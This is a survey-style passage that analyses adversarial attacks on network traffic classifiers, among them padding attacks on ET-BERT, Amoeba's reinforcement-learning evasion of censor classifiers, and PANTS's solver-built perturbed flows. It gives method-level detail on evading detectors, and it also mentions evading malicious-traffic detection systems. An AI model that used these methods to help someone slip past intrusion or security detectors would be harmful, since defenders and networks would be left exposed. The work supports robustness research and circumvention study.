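Against classifiers that read the first ten packets of a flow, the perturber inserted one dummy packet after the user's first packet. When the classifier read headers and payloads, a dummy with 500 optimised bytes cut recall to below 3.52% for every traffic type. Random bytes also reduced recall, but adding more of them had little further effect, whereas adding more optimised bytes lowered recall further.

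A third method optimised the sizes or timing of several dummy packets to fool classifiers that ignore packet content. Five dummies with optimised sizes cut recall to below 11.65% for chat, email and torrent traffic, but random sizes also worked very well for these types. Optimised sizes had a larger advantage over random ones for file transfer, streaming and voice calls. Optimised timing had only a small advantage over random timing for most traffic types.

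The researchers then applied the same perturbations to a different kind of network, a stacked autoencoder, which they had trained on the same dataset.

| What the classifier reads | Perturbation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One packet, header and payload | 20% padding at the start | 82.0% | 42.8% |
| One packet, header and payload | 20% padding at the end | 82.0% | 48.0% |
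| One packet, payload only | 20% padding at the start | 63.2% | 8.4% |
| One packet, payload only | 20% padding at the end | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Ten packets, headers and payloads | One dummy with 750 chosen bytes | 77.4% | 42.9% |
| Packet sizes | Seven dummies | 67.9% | 30.8% |
| Inter-packet delays | Seven dummies | 69.6% | 31.3% |

The perturbations clearly transfer, but this test had no random baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from optimisation. The study also did not retrain any classifier on perturbed traffic. Retraining would probably defeat these perturbations easily, because each traffic type has its own fixed pattern of bytes that a retrained classifier could learn.

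### Pre-padding against ET-BERT

*Adversarial Pre-Padding* (Jing, Fan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finding that ordinary padding barely affects ET-BERT. The model recognised packets almost perfectly from their first 32 bytes, so the researchers concluded that bytes added at the end are too far into the packet to affect the classification. But most of that padding probably never reaches the model. According to the survey by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, ET-BERT takes 128 bytes of each packet as input, while the average packet length in these datasets ranges from 919 to 1,106 bytes.

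The AdvTraffic method changes the front of the packet instead. In a TCP packet, it overwrites the sequence number, acknowledgement number, window size and urgent pointer, which total 12 bytes, then inserts more bytes between the header and the payload. It moves the original header values to the end of the packet so that software on the receiving side can restore the packet. The standard setting of 32 bytes increases the average packet size by between 2.9% and 3.4%.

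AdvTraffic chooses the padding bytes by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. A second transformer, the perturber, takes the packet as altered so far and picks the next byte from the 256 possible values. In the black-box setting, the perturber receives only ET-BERT's label, and the reward is 1 if a new byte changes that label and 0 otherwise. In the white-box setting, the reward depends on how far the byte shifts ET-BERT's output probabilities. Neither setting uses gradients, because they can't be calculated through the step that converts packets into the model's vocabulary.

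Jing and colleagues do not report how many queries training takes. One pass over 48,000 packets, with a query after each of 32 bytes, would need about 1.5 million queries. Making that many is easy with a local copy of the model but unrealistic against a censor's live system.

The table shows ET-BERT's accuracy on single packets. ISCX-VPN and ISCX-Tor each have 12 classes, and CSTNET-TLS has 118.

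| Perturbation | ISCX-VPN | ISCX-Tor | CSTNET-TLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.43% | 99.93% | 99.84% |
| Random bytes at the end | 99.35% | 99.92% | 99.82% |
| Optimised bytes at the end | 91.87% | 99.92% | 99.83% |
| Random bytes at the front | 33.28% | 15.12% | 22.59% |
| Optimised bytes at the front, labels only | 25.68% | 13.67% | 20.25% |

The padding's position accounted for nearly all of the effect, and optimisation lowered accuracy by only another 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points. Access to the output probabilities made little difference, helping slightly on two datasets and giving a worse result than labels alone on ISCX-VPN.

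Optimising the padding bytes made more difference when ET-BERT classified groups of packets. On ISCX-VPN, random bytes at the front cut accuracy from 92.17% to 62.86%, and optimised bytes cut it to 48.99%. On CSTNET-TLS, random bytes cut accuracy from 60.45% to 10.74%, and optimised bytes cut it to 3.90%.

Computing padding bytes separately for each packet is too slow for live traffic, since four steps of the computation take about 100 milliseconds on a powerful graphics card. Jing and colleagues therefore store byte sequences in advance and pick one at random for each packet. This worked about as well as tailoring the bytes to each packet, and altering a packet took about 0.45 milliseconds.

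### How much of the effect comes from the header

Another of their experiments suggests that most of the damage comes from overwriting the header rather than from padding. When they left the header alone and only inserted bytes before the payload, accuracy was higher than in the last row of the table by 34.39 points on ISCX-VPN, 86.03 on ISCX-Tor and 79.5 on CSTNET-TLS, bringing it to about 60%, 99.7% and 99.8%. On the last two datasets, the inserted bytes alone had almost no effect.

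This is consistent with ET-BERT using sequence numbers as a shortcut. The researchers removed addresses and port numbers before giving packets to ET-BERT, so the first eight bytes it read were the sequence and acknowledgement numbers. From those eight bytes alone, it correctly classified 87% of packets in CSTNET-TLS, which has 118 classes. Those numbers contain no information about the application, but they can identify a connection. Jing and colleagues do not state whether they kept each connection's packets together when they divided the data. ET-BERT was almost 100% accurate on single packets from CSTNET-TLS but only 60% accurate on groups of packets, which is another sign that the single-packet results depend on a shortcut.

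An observer could blank out the four header fields and retrain the classifier, which would undo most of the perturbation's effect. But the classifier's accuracy might fall sharply if it depended on those fields. Jing and colleagues tested only classifiers trained on unaltered traffic.

Overwriting the header also creates practical problems. Routers need only the address to forward a packet, but many firewalls follow each connection's sequence numbers and may drop packets whose numbers make no sense. Packets already at the network's size limit have no room for another 32 bytes.

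### Inserting bytes without optimising them

In *RepTC*, Chehade, Ragusa and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller convolutional networks, which they designed to run on cheap devices. The networks have about 25,000 to 55,000 parameters and read the first 218 to 530 bytes of a session. As a stress test, they inserted zeros or random bytes at packet boundaries, in amounts equal to 5% to 30% of the model's original input length.

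They then retrained the same networks on a mix of sessions, of which half were unaltered, a quarter had inserted zeros and a quarter had inserted random bytes. The table gives the results for random bytes as macro-F1, the unweighted mean of the F1 scores of all classes.

| Dataset | Training data | No insertion | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISCXVPN2016 | Unaltered | 95.3% | 75.8% | 77.4% | 77.7% | 76.7% |
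| ISCXVPN2016 | Mixed | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Unaltered | 99.4% | 78.7% | 76.4% | 74.0% | 73.1% |
| USTC-TFC2016 | Mixed | 93.6% | 93.2% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.1% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Unaltered | 98.3% | 54.9% | 49.8% | 44.8% | 40.8% |
| Edge-IIoTset | Mixed | 85.8% | 84.6% | 83.2% | 83.2% | 82.7% |

Most of the drop had already occurred at 5% padding, which is only about 11 bytes for the shortest input. Inserting even a few bytes shifts everything after them, so the header fields are no longer in the positions the model was trained on. Zeros did less harm than random bytes, but 30% padding with zeros still caused a drop of 14 to 34 points.

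Much of this does not show up in accuracy on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset of industrial traffic and attacks. Accuracy was still 93.7% with 30% random bytes, because three types of flooding attack make up about 97.5% of the test sessions.

Training on mixed data recovered between 12 and 42 points on sessions with 30% random bytes, but it lowered the score on unaltered traffic by 3.9 points on ISCXVPN2016, 5.9 on USTC-TFC2016 and 12.5 on Edge-IIoTset. If an observer weights the two scores by their share of the traffic, mixed training improves the combined score only when just under a quarter or more of sessions contain 30% random bytes. This threshold is almost the same for all three datasets, and many observers would see far fewer perturbed sessions than that.

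The recovery is also a best case, because Chehade and colleagues tested the retrained models with the same kinds and amounts of insertion they had used in training. They did not optimise bytes against those models, as someone determined to evade them would.

Ordinary changes in traffic over time can lower accuracy as much as these insertions do. The ISCXVPN2016 model was 96.2% accurate when the researchers split the recordings at random into training and test sets, but 64.4% accurate when they trained it on earlier recordings and tested it on later ones. Random insertions had lowered accuracy to about 70%.

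### Whether larger pre-trained models are more robust

These results give little evidence that size or pre-training protects a classifier. With 32 bytes of padding per packet, ET-BERT lost 74 to 86 points of accuracy. When Jing and colleagues applied the same perturbations to other models, YaTC, another pre-trained transformer, lost 21.5 points on average, and a plain convolutional network lost 17.8. Random bytes worked almost as well as optimised ones on ET-BERT, so tuning the perturbations to it probably doesn't fully explain its larger loss. But the models differ in which bytes they read, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training.

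In *Versatile yet Efficient Network Traffic Analysis*, Lin, Meng and colleagues (2025) compared four pre-trained models on one dataset. Three were transformers, including ET-BERT, and the fourth was their own convolutional model. All four were more sensitive to perturbations of the bytes that mattered most to the model, and the convolutional one was about as sensitive as the others. Training on perturbed samples kept every model's macro-F1 above 0.84, so pre-trained models seem to need this kind of training as much as small ones do.

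Some evidence points the other way. *TrafficLLM* (2025) reports that a classifier built on a large language model coped better than ET-BERT when the researchers hid some packet fields. But hiding a field only removes information, while a perturber can replace the field with bytes chosen to mislead. A fair test would train models of several sizes on the same data, without the header shortcuts, and optimise a separate perturbation against each.

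## Learning from a censor's allow-or-block decisions alone

AdvTraffic can learn from ET-BERT's labels alone, but its training is practical only with a local copy of the model. *Amoeba* (Liu, Diallo and Patras, 2023) presents a method for people who have no such copy and can observe only whether a connection goes through. The method reshapes the traffic of a censorship-circumvention tool one packet at a time. During training, its only feedback from the censor's classifier is a decision to allow or block.

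### Why gradients are unavailable

Amoeba's perturber has no information about which features the censor computes from a flow or what kind of model uses them. The model might be a decision tree, which applies a series of tests, such as whether the average packet is longer than 600 bytes. A tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of these thresholds, so it has no useful gradient.

A neural network has a useful gradient, but an allow-or-block decision hides it. Suppose a score of 1 means ordinary traffic and the censor blocks any flow that scores below 0.5. If padding a packet raises a flow's score from 0.20 to 0.35, the censor still blocks the flow, so the perturber can't tell that the padding helped.

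Amoeba also has to choose each change using only the traffic so far, although the censor may judge the whole flow. Both Amoeba and AdvTraffic use reinforcement learning, which suits this problem because it can credit an action with rewards that arrive several steps later.

### Choosing the next packet

In Amoeba, a small neural network called the policy makes the choices. The state at each step lists the sizes and delays of the packets the tool has tried to send so far and of the packets Amoeba sent in their place. A recurrent network compresses this history to a fixed length before the policy receives it, which loses some detail. When Liu and colleagues reconstructed flows from the compressed version, the average error was about 9% for flows of up to 40 packets and about 19% for flows of 60.

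The policy's action is a size and an extra delay for the next packet. If the chosen size is larger than the waiting data, Amoeba fills the rest of the packet with padding. If it is smaller, the packet carries part of the data, and the remainder is left for the next packet. For example, if 1,000 bytes are waiting and the policy chooses sizes of 400, 350 and 500, the third packet carries the last 250 bytes and 250 bytes of padding. The classifier then receives three packets in the same direction instead of one. Amoeba can therefore change the sequence of packet directions by splitting packets, without adding dummy packets.

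Every perturbed flow has to satisfy these constraints:

Σⱼ p̃ᵢⱼ ≥ pᵢ

φ̃ᵢ₁ ≥ φᵢ and φ̃ᵢⱼ ≥ 0

Here pᵢ is the size of original packet i and φᵢ is the delay before it, while p̃ᵢⱼ and φ̃ᵢⱼ are the size and delay of the j-th packet that replaces packet i. The first line ensures that all the data arrives, and the second ensures that no packet leaves early. The timing rule is stricter than necessary because it forbids shortening any gap, even the one after a packet that has been delayed. Every delay Amoeba adds therefore also postpones the rest of the flow.

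### Reward and policy update

After each packet, the classifier judges the flow so far as if it were complete, because a real flow could end at any point. The policy then receives

reward = C − λ_d × data penalty − λ_t × time penalty

where C is 1 if the classifier allows the flow and 0 if it blocks it, and the two λ values set how much overhead matters. (The paper prints C with a minus sign, which would reward blocked flows. Its description of the feedback, with 1 as the good outcome, requires a plus.) The data penalty includes a charge for each split, because in early trials the policy tended to chop packets into many tiny pieces. When Liu and colleagues set the charge too high, it hardly split packets at all.

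To improve the policy, the training algorithm makes choices that turned out well more likely:

θ ← θ + α × average of [ ∇ log π(a | s) × A(s, a) ]

The policy's parameters are θ, the step size is α, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The advantage A measures how much better the action did than a second network, the critic, predicted. If the critic predicted a future reward of 20 and the action led to 23, the advantage is +3 and the update makes that action more likely in similar states. If the action led to 17 instead, the update would make it less likely. The gradient in this formula is that of the perturber's own network, so the classifier doesn't need to be differentiable. Liu and colleagues also limit how much one round of updates can change the probability of any action, which keeps a few lucky results from distorting the policy.

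### The case for having no upper limit

Liu and colleagues argue that perturbations to traffic, unlike those to images, need no size limit, because the message is unchanged as long as the receiver can recover the original data. They penalize overhead in the reward but don't require low overhead for success.

The argument is sound for the message, but a cap also limits how slow the connection becomes and how far the traffic can drift from what a censor would normally see. The reward includes penalties for slowing the connection. Only the classifier's decision discourages strange-looking traffic, so the policy can produce any strange pattern that this particular classifier allows.

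### Results against six classifiers

Liu and colleagues recorded visits to the landing pages of 25,000 popular sites over ordinary connections, over Tor, and over V2Ray, a tool that carries traffic inside TLS connections. Before perturbation, every classifier was at least 99% accurate at telling tunnelled traffic from ordinary traffic. Tor was easy to recognise because most of its packet sizes were multiples of 536 bytes. V2Ray connections often contain a second TLS handshake, between the browser and the website.

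The classifiers trained on 40% of the recordings and Amoeba on a different 40%, so Amoeba did not have the censor's training data. The remaining 20% was for tuning and testing. Amoeba learned a separate policy for each classifier, and the table gives the results on the test flows.

| Classifier | Tor: success | Data overhead | Time overhead | V2Ray: success | Data overhead | Time overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
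| Stacked autoencoder | 89.0% | 64.8% | 8.7% | 93.8% | 43.2% | 5.5% |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 87.5% | 59.0% | 7.8% | 96.8% | 46.1% | 7.5% |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 98.2% | 58.1% | 6.3% | 89.2% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Decision tree | 96.5% | 39.0% | 5.7% | 97.2% | 40.2% | 8.4% |
| Random forest | 92.0% | 39.1% | 3.7% | 99.4% | 54.0% | 8.3% |
| CUMUL | 93.0% | 44.5% | 6.6% | 96.4% | 51.6% | 10.5% |

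Amoeba's average success rate was 94%, and it did as well against the tree-based models and CUMUL as against the neural networks. The white-box methods that Liu and colleagues ran for comparison, including the blind method, need gradients, so they could not attack those three classifiers.

Liu and colleagues calculate data overhead by dividing the padding by the total data sent, including the padding. Dividing by the original data instead, as *NetGuise* does, raises 39% to 64% and 64.8% to 184%. At the top of the range, Amoeba sent almost two bytes of padding for every byte of real data.

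Amoeba made little use of delays. The original Tor flows averaged 24.5 packets, and Amoeba delayed fewer than eight packets in most of them. It split packets about twice as often as it padded them. The decision tree and the random forest relied far more on packet sizes and directions than on timing, which varies with congestion, so changing sizes misled them more effectively than adding delays.

### Confident mistakes

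A perturbed flow needs a score of only 0.5 to pass, but most scored close to 1 against the three neural networks. This happened even though a flow that scored 0.51 earned the same reward as one that scored 0.99.

Liu and colleagues conclude that Amoeba had learned the classifier's decision boundary. Training may also have favoured high scores indirectly. The policy draws its actions partly at random and every new packet changes the score, so a flow just above 0.5 would often fall below it and lose later rewards. The classifiers probably contributed to the high scores too, because networks that separate their training data almost perfectly tend to give scores near 0 or 1 to almost any input.

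These flows scored so high that a stricter threshold, such as allowing only scores above 0.9, would probably still have let most of them through. A censor that set aside uncertain flows for closer inspection would seldom have inspected these.

The classifiers had learned to separate ordinary traffic from tunnelled traffic. A flow that scores near 1 is therefore unlike the tunnelled examples in the ways the model measures, but it may also be unlike ordinary traffic. *CenShaper* (Hussain, Ortwein and Ensafi, 2026) makes the more general point that misleading a classifier with adversarial perturbations does not ensure that traffic looks legitimate. A censor with a separate detector for unusual traffic might catch flows that the first classifier confidently scored as ordinary, but Liu and colleagues did not test such a detector.

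### What the feedback costs

Amoeba trained for 300,000 steps and queried the classifier once at each step, using two to ten times as many queries as the white-box methods needed. To test whether fewer queries would be enough, Liu and colleagues withheld a random share of the decisions and gave the policy a neutral value of 0.5 instead. With 90% withheld, training used about 30,000 queries and the average success rate was 79%. The success rate fell by an average of 7% against the two tree-based models and 16.5% against the other four. Tree-based models classify a flow by its summary statistics, so a missing decision on a single packet matters less.

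Even 30,000 decisions would be hard to get from a real censor, which does not reveal a decision after each packet. Liu and colleagues suggest opening a series of connections, each one packet longer than the last, until the censor blocks one. Each query then requires at least one connection. They assume the perturber controls many machines on both sides of the censor, since each blocked attempt may make an address or port unusable.

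Measurements of China's national filtering system, the Great Firewall, suggest that each query could take many connections. In *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic*, Wu, Sippe and colleagues found that the firewall blocked payloads of the kind it targets only about a quarter of the time. They therefore sent each payload up to 25 times before concluding that the censor allowed it. A targeted payload would get through all 25 attempts by chance about once in 1,300 cases. With up to 25 connections per query, 30,000 queries could take as many as 750,000 connections. After each block, the firewall also cut the client off from the same server port for three minutes.

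Anonymous, Bock and colleagues report that the censor appears to classify flows deterministically and randomize only the blocking, so sending the same flow enough times would reveal the decision. A perturber who tried each flow only once would wrongly conclude that three quarters of the offending flows were acceptable. The 79% result does not cover this case, because Liu and colleagues withheld decisions but did not replace them with wrong ones.

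The censor's decision may also depend little on packet sizes and delays, which are what Amoeba changes. The rules that Wu and colleagues inferred use the contents of the first packet, including the share of bits set to 1 and the number of printable characters. A policy trained on this censor's decisions would learn little about which sizes and delays to choose.

Evidence is mixed on whether censors use classifiers like those in the *Amoeba* experiments. Vilalonga, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) write in *Obscura* that studies consistently find censors preferring less resource-intensive methods, such as listing proxy addresses and probing suspected servers, to traffic analysis with deep learning. But Hussain and colleagues point to leaked code from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company with ties to the Great Firewall that has exported its products to several countries. The code uses packet sizes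 and directions to recognise circumvention tools. Amoeba alters both features, though a much simpler method than reinforcement learning may be enough to defeat a simple rule.

### Transfer, packet loss and stored profiles

A perturber who cannot query the censor could train Amoeba against a surrogate model. Liu and colleagues tested each classifier on the flows that Amoeba had made for the others. The flows transferred well between similar models, such as the decision tree and the random forest, or the stacked autoencoder and Deep Fingerprinting, but not always between dissimilar ones. The flows made for the recurrent network on V2Ray traffic, which needed only 7.7% data overhead, appear to exploit a weakness specific to that model. A perturber would have to guess roughly what kind of classifier the censor uses.

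Packet loss had a smaller effect. Against Deep Fingerprinting on Tor traffic, a policy trained on recordings without loss succeeded 87.5% of the time, and its success rate fell by 6 to 8 points on recordings with 2.5% to 10% packet loss. For policies trained on recordings with some loss, the success rate fell by at most two points when the loss rate changed.

Speed is a bigger obstacle to live use. On a graphics card, the policy takes 0.37 ms to choose an action, but two thirds of the gaps between packets travelling in the same direction are shorter than that. Liu and colleagues therefore propose storing the shapes of successful flows in advance as profiles, with a copy at each end of the tunnel. The sender follows a profile exactly, filling packets with dummy data when it runs out of real data.

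On Tor traffic, stored profiles raised the data overhead from 39–65% to 61–76%. The time overhead rose far more, from less than 9% to 38–63%, because one original flow often needed several profiles, each requiring a new connection. At 63%, a transfer would take about 2.7 times as long as before. Hussain and colleagues add that the two ends must keep their profile databases synchronised, and that a censor could observe the extra messages.

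### Retests and retraining

*NetGuise* retests an adapted version of Amoeba on the first 30 packets of a flow. The task was harder than the original because Amoeba had to make the classifier choose a particular allowed application from several classes. With all 30 packets available in advance, Amoeba succeeded in 61.7% to 73.7% of cases on three datasets. When it had to commit to each packet in turn, its average success rate on VPN traffic was 13.9%, although 44.1% of flows were still misclassified.

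These numbers do not show that the original results were wrong, because the retest prohibited splitting packets, the action Amoeba had used most, and capped the extra data at 30% of the original, less than half of what Amoeba used in nearly all of its own tests. About a fifth of the adapted version's flows also broke the rules of the test and counted as failures. The adapted version queries the classifier while it perturbs each flow, whereas the original needs queries only for training. The comparison shows how much Amoeba depends on adding a lot of data and splitting packets.

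The same study also tests what happens when the censor and the perturber keep retraining against each other, a question Liu and colleagues left open. Amoeba's targeted success rate on VPN traffic fell from about 60% to 31.6% after the censor retrained once on perturbed flows, and to about 17% after four rounds, even though Amoeba also retrained each time. In practice, the perturber would also have to collect new decisions from the censor in each round.

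Researchers have since used learning from decisions alone outside censorship. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average success rate above 96% against six malicious-traffic detectors.

### Learning from ordinary traffic instead

Two circumvention systems from November 2026 imitate real traffic, so they need no feedback. CenShaper makes each proxy's first 20 data packets resemble connections to a particular web server. It does this by adapting a general model with 160 recorded connections to that server. Both ends derive the same sequence of sizes and delays from a secret they already share, so they have no profile database to synchronise.

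Hussain and colleagues tested five proxy protocols against a method that recognises a TLS handshake inside another TLS connection. CenShaper cut the method's detection rate from over 85% to about 3%, at a false positive rate of 1%. A tree-based classifier trained on other proxies detected only 8.2% of flows that imitated an unfamiliar service, but the same kind of classifier detected 77% when its training data included the imitated servers. Retraining therefore remains a threat here too, although knowing one proxy does little to help the censor find another.

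Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) point out in *obfsgen* that tools that act only when an application has data to send can add bytes and delay, but cannot remove the extra round-trip time that tunnelling causes. Amoeba's live policy has this limitation, but its stored profiles do not, because they can send dummy data when nothing is waiting. The obfsgen system follows its own schedule, generated by a model trained on 23.4 million flows from a campus network. A censor looking for known tunnel patterns did little better than guessing against it, but one with the model's parameters could still distinguish its traffic moderately well.

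## Using a constraint solver to find perturbations that real packets can carry

Amoeba changes packets directly, so a sender could produce the flows it designs. Many classifiers, however, take as input statistics computed from a flow, such as the mean packet size or the longest inter-packet delay. Designing flows that a sender could produce is harder against these classifiers, because a gradient shows which statistics to change but not which packets, and sometimes no packets would give the desired values.

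Jin and Apostolaki (2024), in *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, describe an intrusion detector that uses both the shortest and the longest delay in a flow. A gradient method may raise the shortest delay above the longest, which is impossible in a real flow. Other cases are harder to spot. A flow that lasts 10 seconds at 50 packets per second has 500 packets. If the method lowers the rate to 40 and keeps the duration, the new statistics describe an ordinary flow of 400 packets, but someone who can only add packets could never turn the original into it.

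### How often ordinary methods break the rules

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021), in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, measured how often standard methods produce impossible inputs. They used NSL-KDD, which contains statistics on benign and malicious network connections, and a dataset describing phishing and legitimate web pages. NSL-KDD derives from a 1999 collection.

A program learned the rules from the data by starting with every possible rule of a certain form and deleting each one that a recorded example broke. This left 5,330 rules for NSL-KDD. One of them is that a connection carries no data if its opening handshake is rejected.

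Sheatsley and colleagues then ran projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps of the gradient sign method. After more than ten steps, at least 60% of the altered examples in each dataset broke a rule, and the highest rate was 82%.

Repairing the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features raised the classifier's accuracy by as much as 34%, but this result is for the web pages, not network traffic. Part of the gain came from the scoring, which counted an example as correctly classified if the program could not repair it, as happened with about 40% of the phishing examples. This scoring is fair if the observer discards impossible inputs, but then much of the gain may come from the validity check rather than the classifier.

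A method that altered one feature at a time broke far fewer rules. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, and the program could repair almost all of those. With projected gradient descent, nearly 60% were invalid. The rules are therefore a much smaller obstacle to anyone who takes them into account.

Learned rules also only approximate what is possible. Some reflect coincidences in the recorded traffic, and 1.7% of the genuine connections in the NSL-KDD test set broke rules learned from the training set. A set of statistics can also obey every rule and still be impossible for the perturber to produce, like the flow of 400 packets. Sheatsley and colleagues did not construct any packets.

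Recent work has the same limitation. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) lets the perturber change only features that the sender directly controls, such as statistics on outgoing packets. But it does not fully enforce the dependencies between features or require counts to be whole numbers, and it presents its results as tests on features, not on replayable traffic.

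### A solver for packet sequences

PANTS, which Jin and Apostolaki presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, produces packet sequences. They designed it for network operators who want to test their own classifiers and then retrain them on the misclassified flows.

The system combines an ordinary method for misleading classifiers with a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that searches for values of unknown quantities that meet every condition in a list. The solver returns such values if it finds them, or "unsatisfiable" if it can prove that none exist. "Modulo theories" means that the conditions can include arithmetic as well as logic, for example "x + y is at most 12, and either x or y equals 5".

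PANTS first computes a set of statistics that would mislead the classifier. To find them for a neural network, it can use projected gradient descent. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has no useful gradient, so PANTS can instead use zeroth-order optimisation, which estimates a gradient from the model's outputs. The solver then looks for packets that have those statistics and that the perturber could send.

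### The three-packet example

Jin and Apostolaki illustrate this with a flow of three packets. The perturber sends the first and third, and the other side sends the second. The perturber can delay and pad its own packets.

Let t₁, t₂ and t₃ be the delays before the three packets and s₁, s₂ and s₃ their sizes. The solver has four unknowns: the extra delays d₁ and d₃ and the extra bytes b₁ and b₃. Suppose the first stage has produced a mean delay of k and a mean size of j. The packets then have to satisfy

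(t₁ + d₁ + t₂ + t₃ + d₃) / 3 = k

(s₁ + b₁ + s₂ + s₃ + b₃) / 3 = j

(The paper prints k in both equations, but its text uses j for the mean size.) If the first stage also produced a longest delay of m, at least one of the three delays must equal m and none may exceed it.

The remaining conditions describe what the perturber can do:

d₁, d₃, b₁, b₃ ≥ 0

s₁ + b₁ ≤ 1,500 and s₃ + b₃ ≤ 1,500

d₁ + d₃ ≤ 0.2 × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

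The first line rules out sending packets early or shrinking them. The second keeps packets within 1,500 bytes, the usual size limit on a network. The third limits the total added delay to 20% of the flow's original duration so that the flow still serves its purpose, a requirement called semantic preservation. For example, delaying a voice call's packets might make the call look like web browsing, but it would also make the call unusable.

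For example, suppose the delays in the equations are 10, 30 and 20 milliseconds (ms) and the sizes are 300, 1,400 and 400 bytes. The flow lasts 60 ms, so the perturber can add up to 12 ms.

| Feature | Original flow | Values meant to mislead the classifier | Flow the solver finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 700 bytes | 900 bytes | 900 bytes |
| Longest delay | 30 ms | 25 ms | 30 ms |
| Mean delay | 20 ms | 23 ms | 23 ms |

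The solver cannot satisfy all three values in the middle column at once. The 30 ms delay comes before the second packet, which the perturber does not control, so the longest delay cannot fall to 25 ms. Without the condition on the longest delay, there are many solutions. For example, the perturber could delay the first packet by 4 ms and the third by 5 ms, and add 300 bytes to each. The delays become 14, 30 and 25 ms, and the sizes 600, 1,400 and 700 bytes.

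The example also shows that a solver's guarantee holds only if the conditions it was given match how the traffic behaves. The equations leave t₂ unchanged when the first packet is late, which is correct if the second packet is a reply to the first. If the other side would have sent the second packet at the same time anyway, the delay before it would shrink by d₁ and the calculated mean would be wrong.

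### Adding conditions one at a time

A classifier may use dozens of statistics, and there is rarely a packet sequence that matches every value from the first stage. A flow can often mislead the classifier without matching them all, so PANTS puts the statistics on a common scale and ranks them by how much the first stage changed them. The ranking assumes that the largest changes matter most.

The system then repeats these steps:

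1. It adds the condition for the next feature in the ranking and runs the solver.
2. If the conditions are unsatisfiable, it drops the new one.
3. If the solver finds a packet sequence, PANTS keeps the condition, recomputes the statistics from the packets and runs the classifier on them.

In the invented example, PANTS would keep the conditions on mean size and mean delay and drop the one on the longest delay. It never drops the conditions on what the perturber can do.

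The final check with the classifier is necessary because a flow may no longer fool it once conditions are dropped. The flow in the table, for example, keeps its original longest delay, so the classifier may still recognise it. PANTS continues after a success because further conditions give different misleading flows, and a varied set is more useful for retraining. In Jin and Apostolaki's tests, the success rate rose with the number of features tried and then levelled off. They suggest trying half of the features by default.

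When a classifier reads the packet sequence itself, without computing statistics, PANTS applies the perturber's limits directly to the sequence.

### Long flows and inserted packets

Each extra packet adds unknowns, so the solver can take too long on large flows. When the solver exceeds a time limit, PANTS divides the flow into equal chunks and solves each one separately, often in parallel. It applies the same mean or maximum to every chunk and divides totals, such as the duration, equally among them. It ignores features that it cannot divide sensibly, such as the number of different packet sizes.

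Chunking makes some conditions stricter than they need to be. A flow needs only one 1,400-byte packet to have a maximum packet size of 1,400 bytes, but if it is split into ten chunks that must each have that maximum, it needs ten. The solver may therefore miss valid flows. In practice, doubling the number of chunks from 10 to 20 changed the success rate by only 3%.

Dummy packets cause a bigger problem. The conditions refer to packets in a known order, so each arrangement of dummies needs its own run of the solver. For a flow of n packets and up to q dummies, the number of runs is

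Σ C(n + r, r), for r from 0 to q

where C(n + r, r) is the number of ways to place r dummies among the n real packets. With four packets and up to two dummies, this gives 1 + 5 + 15 = 21 runs. With 100 packets and up to 20 dummies, it gives more than 10²².

PANTS avoids this by inserting dummy packets only at the end of a chunk, so each chunk has one insertion point. Using more chunks adds insertion points, but PANTS still doesn't cover perturbations that insert packets elsewhere.

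### Results for two perturbers

Jin and Apostolaki tested two perturbers. The first controls an end host (the client or the server). It can delay packets by up to 20% of the flow's duration in total, insert up to 20 dummy packets, and pad up to 20% of the packets, all in one direction only. The second sits on the path between the client and the server, like a compromised router, and can only delay packets in one direction, with the same limit on total delay.

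The delay limit only roughly approximates semantic preservation. On a one-minute voice call, it allows 12 seconds of added delay, and the limit alone doesn't stop the perturber from putting all of it into one gap. An operator can add stricter rules for a particular application, as long as they can be written as solver constraints.

The tests covered three tasks.

| Task | Data | Accuracy on unaltered traffic |
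|---|---|---|
| Detecting VPN traffic | 8,577 flows, 71% of them not VPN | 89–94% |
| Identifying a mobile application | 7,134 flows from 18 applications | 77–82% |
| Inferring the resolution of a video call | 37,274 one-second samples, 11 resolutions | 78–82% |

The researchers trained four models for each task. A multilayer perceptron, which is a simple neural network, and a random forest used statistics. A transformer and a convolutional network based on Deep Fingerprinting used the sizes, directions and delays of the first 400 packets.

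PANTS had a median success rate of 35.31% across the combinations of perturber, task and model. Only flows that stayed within the perturber's limits counted as successes. The median was 19.57% for Amoeba and 10.31% for Nasr and colleagues' blind method, which could not attack the two models that use statistics.

The comparison favours PANTS in some ways. The blind method perturbs each packet separately and cannot enforce a limit on a whole flow, which Jin and Apostolaki give as the reason for its low score. Amoeba is a black-box method that they had to adapt to the new limits. PANTS was 51% more likely than Amoeba to succeed from an end host and twice as likely from a point on the network path, where the perturber had fewer options.

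PANTS also gave more consistent results than Amoeba. Against the transformer that identifies applications, with an end-host perturber, its success rate stayed between 99.75% and 100% over repeated runs, while Amoeba's ranged from 76.15% to 93.45%. Consistency matters to an operator comparing two classifiers, because a difference between them could otherwise be due to chance.

The study has no baseline of random delays and padding within the same limits, so it does not show how many of the flows random changes would also have disguised.

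### Why the motivating example is not typical

Jin and Apostolaki open the paper with much higher numbers, reporting that a perturber at an end host misled the multilayer perceptron in 81.12% of cases, the convolutional network in 94.25% and the transformer in 99.80%. In the paper's example, an operator uses a classifier to find real-time traffic, such as online games, and sends it along a fast path with little capacity. The developer of another application could disguise its traffic as game traffic to use that path. A compromised router could do the same to large amounts of ordinary traffic and congest the path.

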